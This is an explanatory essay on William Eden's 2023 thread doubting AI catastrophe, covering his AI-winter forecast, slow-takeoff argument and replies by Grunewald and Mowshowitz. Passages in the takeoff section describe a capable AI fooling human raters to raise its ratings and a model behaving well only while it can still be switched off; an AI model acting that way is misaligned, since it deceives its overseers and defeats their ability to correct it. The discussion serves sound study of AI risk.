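# William Eden's 2023 thread on why he was not worried about AI catastrophe

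## The thread, its author and how it spread

On 28 February 2023 William Eden, a biotechnology investor, posted a 66-part thread on Twitter (now X) explaining why he was "personally not worried yet" that artificial intelligence would destroy humanity. He predicted that the AI boom would end in a bust, and argued that AI was much more likely to become powerful gradually than overnight. He also complained that social incentives made it hard to think clearly about the danger, and advised nearly everyone to stop panicking.

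Eden was answering the worry that advanced AI will kill humanity or permanently take control from it. That outcome is usually called "AI doom", and a "doomer" is someone who thinks it likely. His thread is worth reading closely in large part because he had spent some fifteen years around the people who took the idea most seriously, whereas many people who dismissed it in 2023 had not thought about it much.

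### Who Eden is

Eden's career is in economics and biotechnology, not AI. Jarvis (2022) introduced him in *97*, a June 2022 episode of the podcast *Narratives*, as an entrepreneur in residence and biotech investor. He had studied economics at Dartmouth College and worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the financial crisis. He then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and joined two health startups. After that, he spent six years working for the investor Peter Thiel, leading the team that handled Thiel's personal early-stage biotech investments.

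He told Jarvis that he didn't spend most of his days on tech companies, but some of what he said about investing seems to anticipate the thread. He said that returns tend to get worse when more money goes into venture capital. He also said that drug research follows fashions: every company chases the same uncertain target, the target fails repeatedly, and investors then avoid the whole field, as they had with Alzheimer's disease. Someone who has watched that happen has a model for how an AI boom might end, though it comes from another industry and may not fit AI.

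His other qualification is his early connection to the "rationalists", a loose community devoted to better reasoning and, for many of its members, to the risks of AI. Near the top of the thread, Eden says he found the blog Overcoming Bias around 2007, before LessWrong existed. LessWrong is a forum that grew out of the blog and became the community's main meeting place. Its founder, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long argued that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone. Eden acknowledges that many of the core people had already met on older mailing lists, and that some of them had thought about the subject more than he had.

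He was close to them all the same. Yudkowsky officiated at his wedding, and Eden described him to Jarvis as a sort of elder figure and a founder of the modern rationality movement. He also praised the rationalist habit of turning disagreements into bets, which he thought "keeps people a little bit saner". He had signed up for cryonics (the freezing of bodies or brains after death in the hope of later revival), and he said that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had disproved the comfortable view that nothing big happens any more. So his relaxed attitude to AI didn't have the usual explanation, that the topic seems too much like science fiction.

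### The months after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions, write essays or produce computer code. Within about two months it reportedly had 100 million monthly users. In February 2023 Microsoft put a related model into its Bing search engine, and the resulting chatbot, internally named Sydney, wrote declarations of love to a newspaper columnist and threats to other users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #2*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Microsoft had seemingly been testing a prototype in other markets for a year.

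That newsletter also covered other AI news from the week of Eden's thread. OpenAI cut the price of ChatGPT for software developers by 90 percent and published a statement on its plans for far more capable systems. Elon Musk was looking to found a rival company. Chinese firms were rushing to build their own chatbots.

Yudkowsky had given a long interview to *Bankless*, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency, in which he said he expected AI to kill everyone and saw very little hope of preventing it. The interview spread well beyond the rationalist community. By the end of the month, Eden was describing his Twitter feed as "full of panicked takes about imminent AI apocalypse and certain doom".

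### The terms of the argument

Eden wrote for people who already knew the jargon, and he defined almost none of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. ChatGPT was clearly not AGI in early 2023, and people disagreed about whether bigger versions of the same kind of system would be.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. For a weak system, this is more or less ordinary engineering, since people can switch off a chatbot that misbehaves and try again. The fear is about a system so capable that nobody can switch it off, which would make a mistake in its goals permanent.

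This is why "takeoff", the transition from today's AI to AI far beyond human ability, is important. In a slow takeoff the transition is gradual, and people can study, use and learn from the intermediate systems. In a hard takeoff it is sudden and leaves little or no time to react, so anyone who expects one has to solve alignment in advance, mostly in theory. People who expect a slow takeoff can hope to solve it along the way by practising on systems that are not yet dangerous.

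An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after expectations are disappointed. The field had gone through two, one beginning in the 1970s and one in the late 1980s. In February 2023, investors were putting large sums into AI, and hardly anyone expected a third. Eden acknowledged how unlikely his prediction of one would sound by opening that part of the thread with "AI winter? At this hour??"

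### How the thread runs

He lists four propositions in post 3 and then takes them in order.

| Posts | Subject | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Opening, his background, the four propositions | 4 |
| 5–27 | Another AI winter is coming | 23 |
| 28 | An aside on how long the thread is getting | 1 |
| 29–44 | A slow takeoff is much more likely than a hard one | 16 |
| 45–57 | Social incentives distort the debate | 13 |
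| 58–64 | Panic does not help | 7 |
| 65–66 | Close | 2 |

Eden's discussion of a possible AI winter takes up more than a third of the thread. He begins with computing power and doubts that the world can supply enough of it to reach AGI with existing methods. He then considers whether AI products can pay for themselves, which he expects to decide whether a winter comes. Next he discusses reliability, with self-driving cars as his main example, and finally the signs of a bubble in the markets. Up to this point he has said almost nothing about people dying, and the word "alignment" first appears in post 37.

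The part on takeoff is closer to his original question. Eden first explains why the AI of early 2023 looked to him like the beginning of a gradual process. He then describes how such a process could help, since people would make survivable mistakes and could work on alignment with real systems. The last five posts of this part, 40 to 44, mostly cover possible arguments for a hard takeoff.

In post 45, Eden turns from AI to the people who talk about it. He describes how belief in imminent AGI spread through his circle, recounts a bet with Yudkowsky about a computer Go match, and points out that companies and safety organisations both gain from making AI sound momentous. He then advises the general public not to panic, but explicitly exempts AI researchers from this advice.

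Eden never explains how the four propositions add up to not being worried. The most natural reading is that an AI winter would delay the danger, while a slow takeoff would give people a chance to deal with it once it arrived. His remarks on social incentives give a reason to discount the confidence of the many people who disagreed with him. Only the advice is offered as good whether or not he is right about AI. He writes that changing all of one's life plans is unlikely to improve the odds in either case.

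On this reading, the arguments can fail separately. If no AI winter comes, the takeoff might still be slow, and people might still have time to learn. A collapse in funding would postpone AGI without making it any safer once built. The longest part of the thread therefore bears least directly on whether AI will kill everyone, though it does bear on when that question becomes urgent.

### What he commits himself to

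The word "yet" in the opening post is an important qualification. Eden calls the eventual arrival of very strong agents, meaning AI systems that act effectively in pursuit of goals, "a near certainty", and he does not think AGI is impossible or centuries away. He also observes that the people working on alignment admit they don't know how to solve it.

He goes further than that towards the doomers' view when he explains why he is still having children and saving money, writing that "we have several decades left before the future is out of our hands". Taken literally, this means that the future will leave human hands at some point. He doesn't say whether he expects that to be a disaster, a managed handover or something else, and the thread would be clearer if he had. He seems to disagree with the doomers much more about timing, suddenness and confidence than about whether AI will one day be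 powerful enough to take charge.

He is equally guarded about hard takeoff. He says an algorithmic breakthrough might suddenly let a desktop computer run an AGI, and he finds that hard to rule out completely. He would be surprised if instant death by AGI turned out to be "extremely likely". This is a weak claim, because someone who put the chance of such a death at one in five, and was terrified, could still agree with it.

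Eden gives no probability of doom and none for his four propositions. He says only that slow takeoff is "much more likely". He gives a rough date for the winter, expecting investors to lose money and cut their spending on computing within "a few years", but he doesn't say how large a cut would count. This makes his predictions hard to score, because people who agree on all the facts can judge the thread badly wrong or roughly right depending on the thresholds they choose.

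### A quick thread, not an essay

Some of the thread's vagueness comes from how quickly Eden wrote it. He says in post 3 that he is composing as he goes. In post 4 he admits that there is a better version of the thread, with links and citations, but says that given the frenzy of the moment he is "opting for the quick thread I can write". The thread has no links, and its closest thing to a source is an estimate of what a ChatGPT query costs, which he credits to the hosts of the *All-In* podcast and then lowers, citing analysts he doesn't name.

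It would be unfair to hold the thread to the standard of a paper. But Eden's claims about chips, costs and profits need figures, and readers who want to check those claims have to find the figures themselves.

Eden writes as if he were thinking aloud among friends he expects to annoy. He wonders whether he is "just terminally contrarian". Twenty-eight posts in, having covered only one point, he jokes that he can see where this is heading. He also keeps raising points against his own case. He claims that society would learn from AI accidents that fall short of extinction, then cites COVID as the best evidence that it wouldn't. While describing belief in AGI as spreading like a contagion, he concedes that people updating correctly on new evidence might look the same from outside.

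Eden is most uncomfortable when writing about other people. Before the posts on social incentives, he warns that what follows isn't really a hard argument and that it casts doubt on the rationality of many people he knows. Near the end of those posts he admits that "part of me dreads even writing this thread". He reports that people in his circle had come to face a social penalty for saying that maybe everyone won't die. His admission is probably part candour and part bid for sympathy. It also shows that he was addressing the rationalists, since an investor with no ties to them would have faced no such penalty for writing the same 66 posts.

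### How far it travelled

No count of the thread's views or likes has been found, so it is unknown how many people saw it on Twitter. Thread Reader, a service that combines a thread's posts into a single page, has a copy. The only other known records of its spread are two replies.

Mowshowitz covered the thread within days in *AI #2*, which he posted on his own site and on LessWrong. He called it a "mega-tweetstorm" and gave it three sentences, in which he mentioned the winter, the slow takeoff and the social dynamics but left out the advice against panic. An early part of the issue dealt with short-term developments, and a middle part dealt with the danger that AI destroys everything of value. Eden had written his thread to explain why he didn't fear that danger, but Mowshowitz put it in the early part, under "Market Perspectives", among notes on Microsoft's pricing and the prospects for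 AI startups. That placement seems reasonable given how Eden had divided up his 66 posts.

About a month after the thread, Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, published a much longer response on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He urged readers to read the whole thread first, but addressed only its prediction of an AI winter. Commenters argued mostly about Grunewald's own forecast.

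No known LessWrong post simply links to the thread. The known forum posts about it are replies to Eden from two people, both of whom focused mainly on the AI winter.

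## The prediction of another AI winter

In posts 5 to 27, Eden argued that the world's computing power could grow only about another hundredfold, which he thought was too little for existing methods to reach AGI. He therefore expected the models to stay too unreliable for the work that holds most of the economic value. Products that could do only low-value work wouldn't earn enough to satisfy investors, who would pull back within "a few years".

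Both earlier winters had followed disappointments of this kind. The first, from 1974 to 1980, came after promises such as Herbert Simon's in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. The second, from 1987 to 1993, came after expert systems and early neural networks failed to scale up. In his reply to Eden, Grunewald blamed both winters mainly on AI's failure to produce impressive results, and thought a third would depend on whether AI met investors' expectations.

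### How much more computing power

Eden expected the world's total compute, the computation available for training and running AI models, to grow by at most "another 2 orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, looked "weaker and weaker" to him. He also worried that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips.

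Grunewald thought Moore's law might last for decades, but he mainly replied that chips are only one source of growth. Companies can also spend more, and better algorithms can get the same result from fewer operations. He combined all three in a rough model. Chips would double in performance per dollar every 1.5 to 3.1 years until 2030, and half as fast after that. Better algorithms would keep halving the computation needed, and spending on the largest training runs would double every 6 to 10 months up to a ceiling of $10 billion. In the model, there was a 50 percent chance by 2040 of a training run equivalent to 10^35 operations on the hardware and methods of 2022. That is about a hundred billion times the largest run he knew of, and he thought it would probably be enough for AI that transforms the economy.

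Commenters criticized the model's treatment of algorithmic progress. Researchers had measured that rate only for image recognition, and their estimates ranged from a halving every 4 months to a halving every 25, which one commenter called "completely different worlds". Still, Grunewald had noticed a gap in Eden's argument that doesn't depend on the model. Investors in 2023 mostly weren't paying for AGI. They wanted useful products and a return within ten years, so a long wait for AGI wouldn't necessarily have driven them away.

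The total has since grown about as much as Eden thought it ever would. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates chip sales in "H100-equivalents", which count each chip by its computing speed relative to the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its figures for January 2022 to March 2023 add up to about 0.4 million. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by September 2025 at roughly 16 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6 times over the following year or so, which would bring the total to about 42 million, or about a hundred times the 0.4 million sold by March 2023.

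But that starting figure is too low. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so they miss many chips already running when Eden wrote. If the true total in early 2023 was twice that figure, compute has grown about fiftyfold, and at the current pace it would pass a hundredfold in about nine more months. Compute has either already passed Eden's ceiling or is likely to pass it soon, less than five years after he proposed it.

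The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than the world total if one company takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that for frontier language models it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that gives a hundredfold increase in under three years. People usually have this figure in mind when they talk about scaling, but Eden's limit wasn't about it.

He had a point about the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that they have historically become only about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which compounds to about two and a half times over three and a half years. Nearly all the rest of the growth came from buying more of them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. Grunewald had correctly listed an increased willingness to spend as perhaps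 the most important source of future compute, which Eden, though an investor, had missed.

But spending probably can't grow like this forever. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The leading laboratories have expanded their compute faster, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculated that they could reach about 80 percent within five years if they kept quadrupling their compute annually while the world's total tripled. After that, the same growth would require capital spending to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Eden wrote of "lots of trends that can't clearly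 continue", but this one has lasted much longer than he expected.

### When 99 percent isn't good enough

Eden asked which parts of the economy could tolerate solutions that are 99 percent correct, and answered "ones that don't create/capture most of the value". He thought adding a third or fourth nine (99.9 or 99.99 percent) was far harder than getting the first two.

The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose a job consists of many steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the whole job. The chance of success is then the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

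| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 99% of the time looks almost perfect on a single question, but it would fail a 100-step job nearly two times in three. At 99.9% accuracy, it would fail about one time in ten.

Grunewald replied that people judge AI by its newest abilities, which are always its least reliable, and that once a system does something dependably, they stop being impressed by it. His example was sorting lists of single-digit numbers. Two years earlier, a researcher who writes as janus had given GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, 32 worked examples and asked it to sort lists. It correctly sorted 10 of 50 lists of five numbers and none of 50 lists of ten. A prompt that looked like computer code, with no examples, raised those scores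 to 38 and 2. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of ten numbers, and it sorted all of them. When he put five such lists into one request, it got four right.

This is good evidence that reliability improves, but it doesn't answer Eden's question. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate not much above half, and Eden was asking about the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent. Grunewald would have needed to test thousands of lists to detect that difference. Also, nobody would pay for a language model to sort single digits.

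Grunewald partly agreed with Eden about self-driving cars, Eden's main example. Eden had written that it was "hard to overstate" how far keeping a car between cones in a desert is from driving through a busy city. Grunewald agreed that driving consists of many subtasks, and that failing at any one of them can mean failing at the whole. He suspected that the last tenth of them are harder than all the rest, so the cars seem almost ready for years. He thought this made a winter only slightly more likely, because companies working on driverless cars had raised more than $12 billion in 2021 despite a decade of disappointment, and because mistakes in most uses of a language model aren't fatal.

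Both have since proved partly right about self-driving cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities, so the problem was solvable. But Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and General Motors stopped funding its own robotaxi business, Cruise, in 2024. Anyone who expected language models to follow the same timetable would have had good reason to sell.

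Early evidence from offices was mixed too. In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz covered an experiment that gave writing tasks to 444 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT worked considerably faster and produced better writing. Two weeks later, only 33 percent of them were using it in their real jobs, and Mowshowitz thought this showed that the experimental tasks had been unusually well suited to it. In *AI #2*, he had predicted that developers could cut a model's rate of invented facts from 20 percent to 2 percent, but not to the level that self-driving cars need. Eden had a similar view of the technology, but Mowshowitz thought that 2 percent would be good enough for a great many uses.

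He was right about that, and the table helps to explain why. Its figures assume that nobody notices a mistake until the job has failed. If a model gets 99 percent of its steps right and catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and a 100-step job succeeds 90 percent of the time. Programming suits this kind of correction because an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task by itself) can run the code, see it fail and try again. ChatGPT in early 2023 answered one message at a time. By late 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

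Mathematics is an even clearer case, since a proof with one wrong step isn't a proof. Yet the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Epoch AI. Mathematicians can use a tool that makes mistakes because they can check what it produces. Eden's reliability argument still has force where checking is slow or expensive, or where the first mistake does the damage. But his claim about where most of the value lies has failed badly in software, which turned out to be a very large market.

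### The price of a query

Eden's most specific claim about profits was that ChatGPT cost too much to run to be viable for web search. The *All-In* estimate put a ChatGPT query at about ten times the cost of a Google search, and his analysts said three to five times. He thought even the lower figure was too high, because in search "something like a 10% improvement is a killer app".

The next day, OpenAI made its 90 percent price cut for developers, offering the model behind ChatGPT at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of its existing models of the same generation. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and 1,000 of them come to about 750 words. Mowshowitz's reaction was "well, whoops", because Eden had just explained that some uses of language models were too expensive.

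Eden was talking about cost, though, and a company can set its price well below that. Mowshowitz himself said he wouldn't have been surprised if OpenAI, with Microsoft's wealth behind it, was losing money on every request to discourage potential competitors. But he assumed that OpenAI had also made some dramatic savings, and OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributed the price cut to a 90 percent reduction in its own costs since December. If that was true, and if Eden's analysts were using December's costs, a query that had cost three to five times as much as a Google search now cost half as much as one or less. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the analysts were using December's costs or February's, and if they were using February's, their estimate already included some of the saving.

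Grunewald's answer did not rely on OpenAI's claims. The performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a threefold gap would close in about 3.3 years and a fivefold gap in about 4.9, which Grunewald rounded to a range of 3 to 6 years. He assumed no improvement in the software that runs the models and no fall in the cost of ordinary search. He also cited an estimate that ChatGPT's hardware cost $700,000 a day. With 13 million daily users, that was about $1.60 per user per month, while a subscription cost $20.

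Even this was much too cautious. Epoch AI has found that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, a fivefold gap closes in about nine months. This was the weakest step in Eden's argument, and it probably stopped holding within a year.

Eden seems to have moved on from the argument by August 2023, when Mowshowitz quoted him in *AI #27*. Eden wrote that everyone had thought ChatGPT would kill search by being better, but instead "it killed search because all the top search results are utter gibberish" generated by machines. He was joking, not retracting the argument, but he described ChatGPT as having already displaced search, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it cost too much to compete.

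### Grunewald's 5 percent

Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5 percent, defining a winter as a drop of at least 50 percent in annual global investment in AI. He disclosed that a winter would leave him with little work in AI governance, but said he would be relieved if one came because he thought humanity was unprepared for what AI might become.

Grunewald expected complaints that he was too optimistic about AI's progress. He got a few, but many more readers, mostly outside the Effective Altruism Forum, said he made a winter sound too likely. On the forum, two commenters thought 5 percent was too low for the fall in investment he had defined. One said that the dot-com crash would probably have met the definition, yet nobody calls the years after it an "internet winter", because people used the internet more every year. This commenter put the chance of such a fall above 30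 percent, and thought an "AI autumn" very likely, in which investment holds steady while progress slows and the hype fades. The other put the chance of the fall well above 30 percent, because investment always goes through booms and busts. Grunewald conceded that the measure was permissive and said he had chosen it to be charitable to Eden.

The two commenters were right about the measure, and Grunewald's own footnotes support them. Corporate investment in AI fell by 49 percent from 2014 to 2015, and hardly anyone remembers that as a winter. The problem is worse now because capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, cutting it in half would only return it to its level about 16 months earlier. That would be a disaster for chip makers, but AI would still have far more money than it had in 2023.

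Some readers were more sympathetic to Eden. One calculated that spending on training runs had been growing tenfold every two years, and that at this rate a run would cost $100 billion by 2032, about three times Google's research budget. This reader also expected good training text to run out well before 2030. Another thought progress had already slowed, since GPT-4 had arrived nearly three years after GPT-3, while GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 by about a year. But this reader doubted that a pause in progress would end the boom, because businesses had barely begun to use existing models. Someone else predicted that annual investment could exceed $1 trillion by 2030 if AGI was on its way this decade. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach that rate within the year.

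### Revenue, losses and the bubble

Eden expected AI to be good for "automating low cost/risk/importance work" and thought this wouldn't bring in enough money. He was wrong about revenue by a wide margin. Grunewald reported that OpenAI hoped to take in $200 million in 2023 and called its target of $1 billion for 2024 "staggering". OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing of 2 November that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

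But the same filing showed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after an operating profit in the one before. Compute is much of the reason. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure in those three months, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper, but customers want the newest models, which Anthropic has to train and run. Grunewald had thought that ChatGPT and many similar products would be profitable within one or two years, if they weren't already. That may be true of individual products, but it was too optimistic about the companies that make them.

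Eden's argument therefore failed at a step that neither of them had examined closely, the assumption that investors would leave if AI companies kept losing money. The companies did keep losing money, but investors gave them much more funding because revenue was growing so fast that the losses looked like a cost of growth. Nearly four years after the thread, "a few years" have passed without an AI winter, so the forecast has failed on its timing.

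His description of the market as "a classic bubble scenario" has held up better. In March 2023, Mowshowitz noted that generative AI startups were together worth $48 billion, six times the 2020 figure, and that most of this seemed to be OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, roughly thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. These are due over many years, but the company can pay them only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly, and quarterly growth had just slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent.

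The large technology companies are also running short of profits to fund construction. By May 2026, capital spending was consuming most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out, according to Epoch AI. The Next Web reported in October, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they brought in. Such companies must draw down savings or borrow. Debt makes a bust more dangerous because borrowers must repay on schedule even if the data centres earn nothing.

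Grunewald singled out Character.AI as a company that might disappoint. It let people chat with invented characters and had raised more than $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. Grunewald had argued that failures like this wouldn't bring on an AI winter, because better general-purpose models would be their most likely cause, and so far he has been right.

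Mowshowitz briefly discussed the thread in *AI #2*, noting that AI could deserve a great deal of hype and investment and still get too much of both. British railway shares lost about 60 percent of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the railways still changed the country. A similar crash is quite possible in the next few years. Eden, however, predicted a bust because he expected the products to disappoint, while the danger now is that companies have built and committed money faster than even very successful products can pay for. If the crash comes, he will have predicted it mostly for the wrong reason.

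## The case for a slow takeoff

An AI winter would only postpone the danger, so Eden still had to explain why he wasn't more afraid of what would come after it. In posts 29 to 44, he argued for two independent claims: that AI would rise to far superhuman abilities gradually, and that a gradual rise would be much safer than a sudden one.

### Why he expected a gradual rise

Eden gave four reasons for expecting a slow takeoff: the world is complex, the AI systems of early 2023 were piecemeal, none of them had "closed the loop" on self-improvement, and computing power was limited. Computing power has since grown about as much as he thought it ever would.

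Self-improvement is the most important of these. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why. In its example, a programming assistant does 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 2 percent, then 5, then 50, and an AGI could by definition do all of it, much faster than people and in millions of copies. If AI's share of the work rises through all those steps, people can watch progress speed up gradually, but they get no such warning if the share jumps from almost nothing to almost everything.

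Eden was right that nobody had closed this loop in early 2023. That showed that a takeoff hadn't started, but it was weak evidence about how fast one would go. The complexity of the world should slow down anything that needs factories, clinical trials or the cooperation of many people, but it should slow AI research less, because that mostly needs computers. An AI could therefore become very good at improving AI before it was much use at anything else.

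The systems have also become less piecemeal. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that as models got better at predicting text, they also got better at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Eden conceded that talent was flooding into the field. More researchers have more chances to find the sudden algorithmic breakthrough that he couldn't quite rule out.

### How slow is slow?

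Eden guessed that getting from a working AGI to "absolute superhuman dominance" would take "months-years". That looks slow next to Yudkowsky's view that only a tiny gap separates human from superhuman skill, but it counts as "moderate" on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts. Bostrom called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries, and "fast" if it lasted minutes to days.

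Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and probably the best-known defender of slow takeoff, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas world output has been growing by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Everyone would therefore notice a slow takeoff long before it finished. Christiano expected one because a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one and often nearly as useful, so merely good AI should transform the economy before superhuman AI exists.

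Eden measures takeoff from the arrival of AGI, while Christiano also considers the economic growth before it. Suppose growth stays near 3 percent until somebody builds AGI, superhuman AI follows eighteen months later, and world output then doubles within a year. Eden's guess would be correct, but Christiano would call the takeoff fast. Now suppose that ordinary AI products first double world output over four years, and that AGI then becomes superhuman in six months. Christiano would call this takeoff slow, although the most dangerous stage, from AGI to superhuman AI, would be a third as long as in the first case.

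Other people use "slow" to mean smooth, without big jumps. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a jumpy one. Eden's argument depends on both smoothness and time, because people can practise on systems that resemble the dangerous ones only if progress is smooth, and companies and governments need time to react. At the lower end of Eden's range, they would have only months.

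### From slow to safe

Eden's hope that people would survive their early mistakes and practise alignment on real systems is plausible, but it depends on more than a slow takeoff. The early failures have to be visible, because nobody can learn from a fault that a model hides or that its makers never look for. The lessons have to carry over to stronger systems, which may fail in new ways. And people have to act on what they learn, even when that means giving up money or a lead over competitors. If any of these conditions fails, even a ten-year takeoff could end in disaster.

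Eden himself cites COVID as a failure to learn, which counts against the assumption that people will learn from AI failures. COVID was also a fairly easy case, since everyone could see the damage and much of what people learned would apply to the next pandemic. With AI, the failures may be harder to see and the lessons may go out of date within a year.

Christiano believed in a slow takeoff but still worried about AI. In *AI #2*, Mowshowitz named him as a reasonable person who thought things would probably turn out fine but still considered AI the world's biggest problem. Eden could have held the same views on takeoff speed and been just as worried.

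He also thought that halting progress would carry its own risks. If researchers stop while chip makers carry on, whoever resumes the research can suddenly use far more computing power, which makes a jump in AI capabilities more likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* likewise concludes that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late.

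### The trouble with learning by release

OpenAI made a similar case in the week of Eden's thread. It said that releasing weaker systems and learning from them would help avoid situations in which humanity gets only one chance. Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's plan in the newsletter that mentioned Eden, and his objections also apply to Eden's argument.

He complained that releases speed up the race to AGI. Each impressive product attracts competitors, which shortens the period in which people are supposed to learn.

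Mowshowitz also expected most methods developed on weak systems to fail on strong ones. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers and rewarding the highly rated ones. He thought this could reduce a chatbot's invented facts if the raters checked its claims and punished inventions harshly. But a much more capable system could work out how to fool the raters, and its ratings would rise just as if it had become more honest.

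Mowshowitz's last objection was that a company which keeps releasing slightly stronger systems will eventually release one that is dangerous if its safeguards fail. He thought the company probably wouldn't notice at once, and that the safeguards would stop working at exactly that point. The company would then have only one chance to get that release right, which is the situation OpenAI had hoped to avoid. He didn't think ChatGPT or GPT-4 was close to this point, but he doubted that a company built around constant releases could stop when it got there.

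Eden's best answer is that the alternative is worse. Without working systems, researchers have to solve alignment in theory, and as he noted, they admit they don't know how. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it. Small steps also let researchers test whether a method that worked on one generation of models still works on the next.

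This is a good answer for every step except the last, because nobody can safely run that test on a system whose failure would be fatal. Whether people get a warning depends largely on how closely the last step resembles the earlier ones. They will have some warning if safety methods get a little worse with each generation, but may have none if a model behaves well only because it can detect that people can still switch it off. The answer also doesn't address the race.

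### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Since 2023, AI has begun to do some of the work of developing AI, but the laboratories and their critics disagree about how much. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

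However, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the parts of a project that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time to build a model, and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project gets only about 1.4 times faster. Each statement also suited its occasion, one a safety report and the other an interview about a run of product launches. The report probably deserves more weight, since Google backed it with measurements.

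The evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with unusually deep access to the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. If the acceleration compounds, her naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

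But a speed-up doesn't show what caused it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's pace of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough then to have caused this. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, so it may have got the same one-off benefit a year later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's data also fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, which would be a real but less dramatic acceleration.

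OpenAI's figures are the most striking. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of its models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

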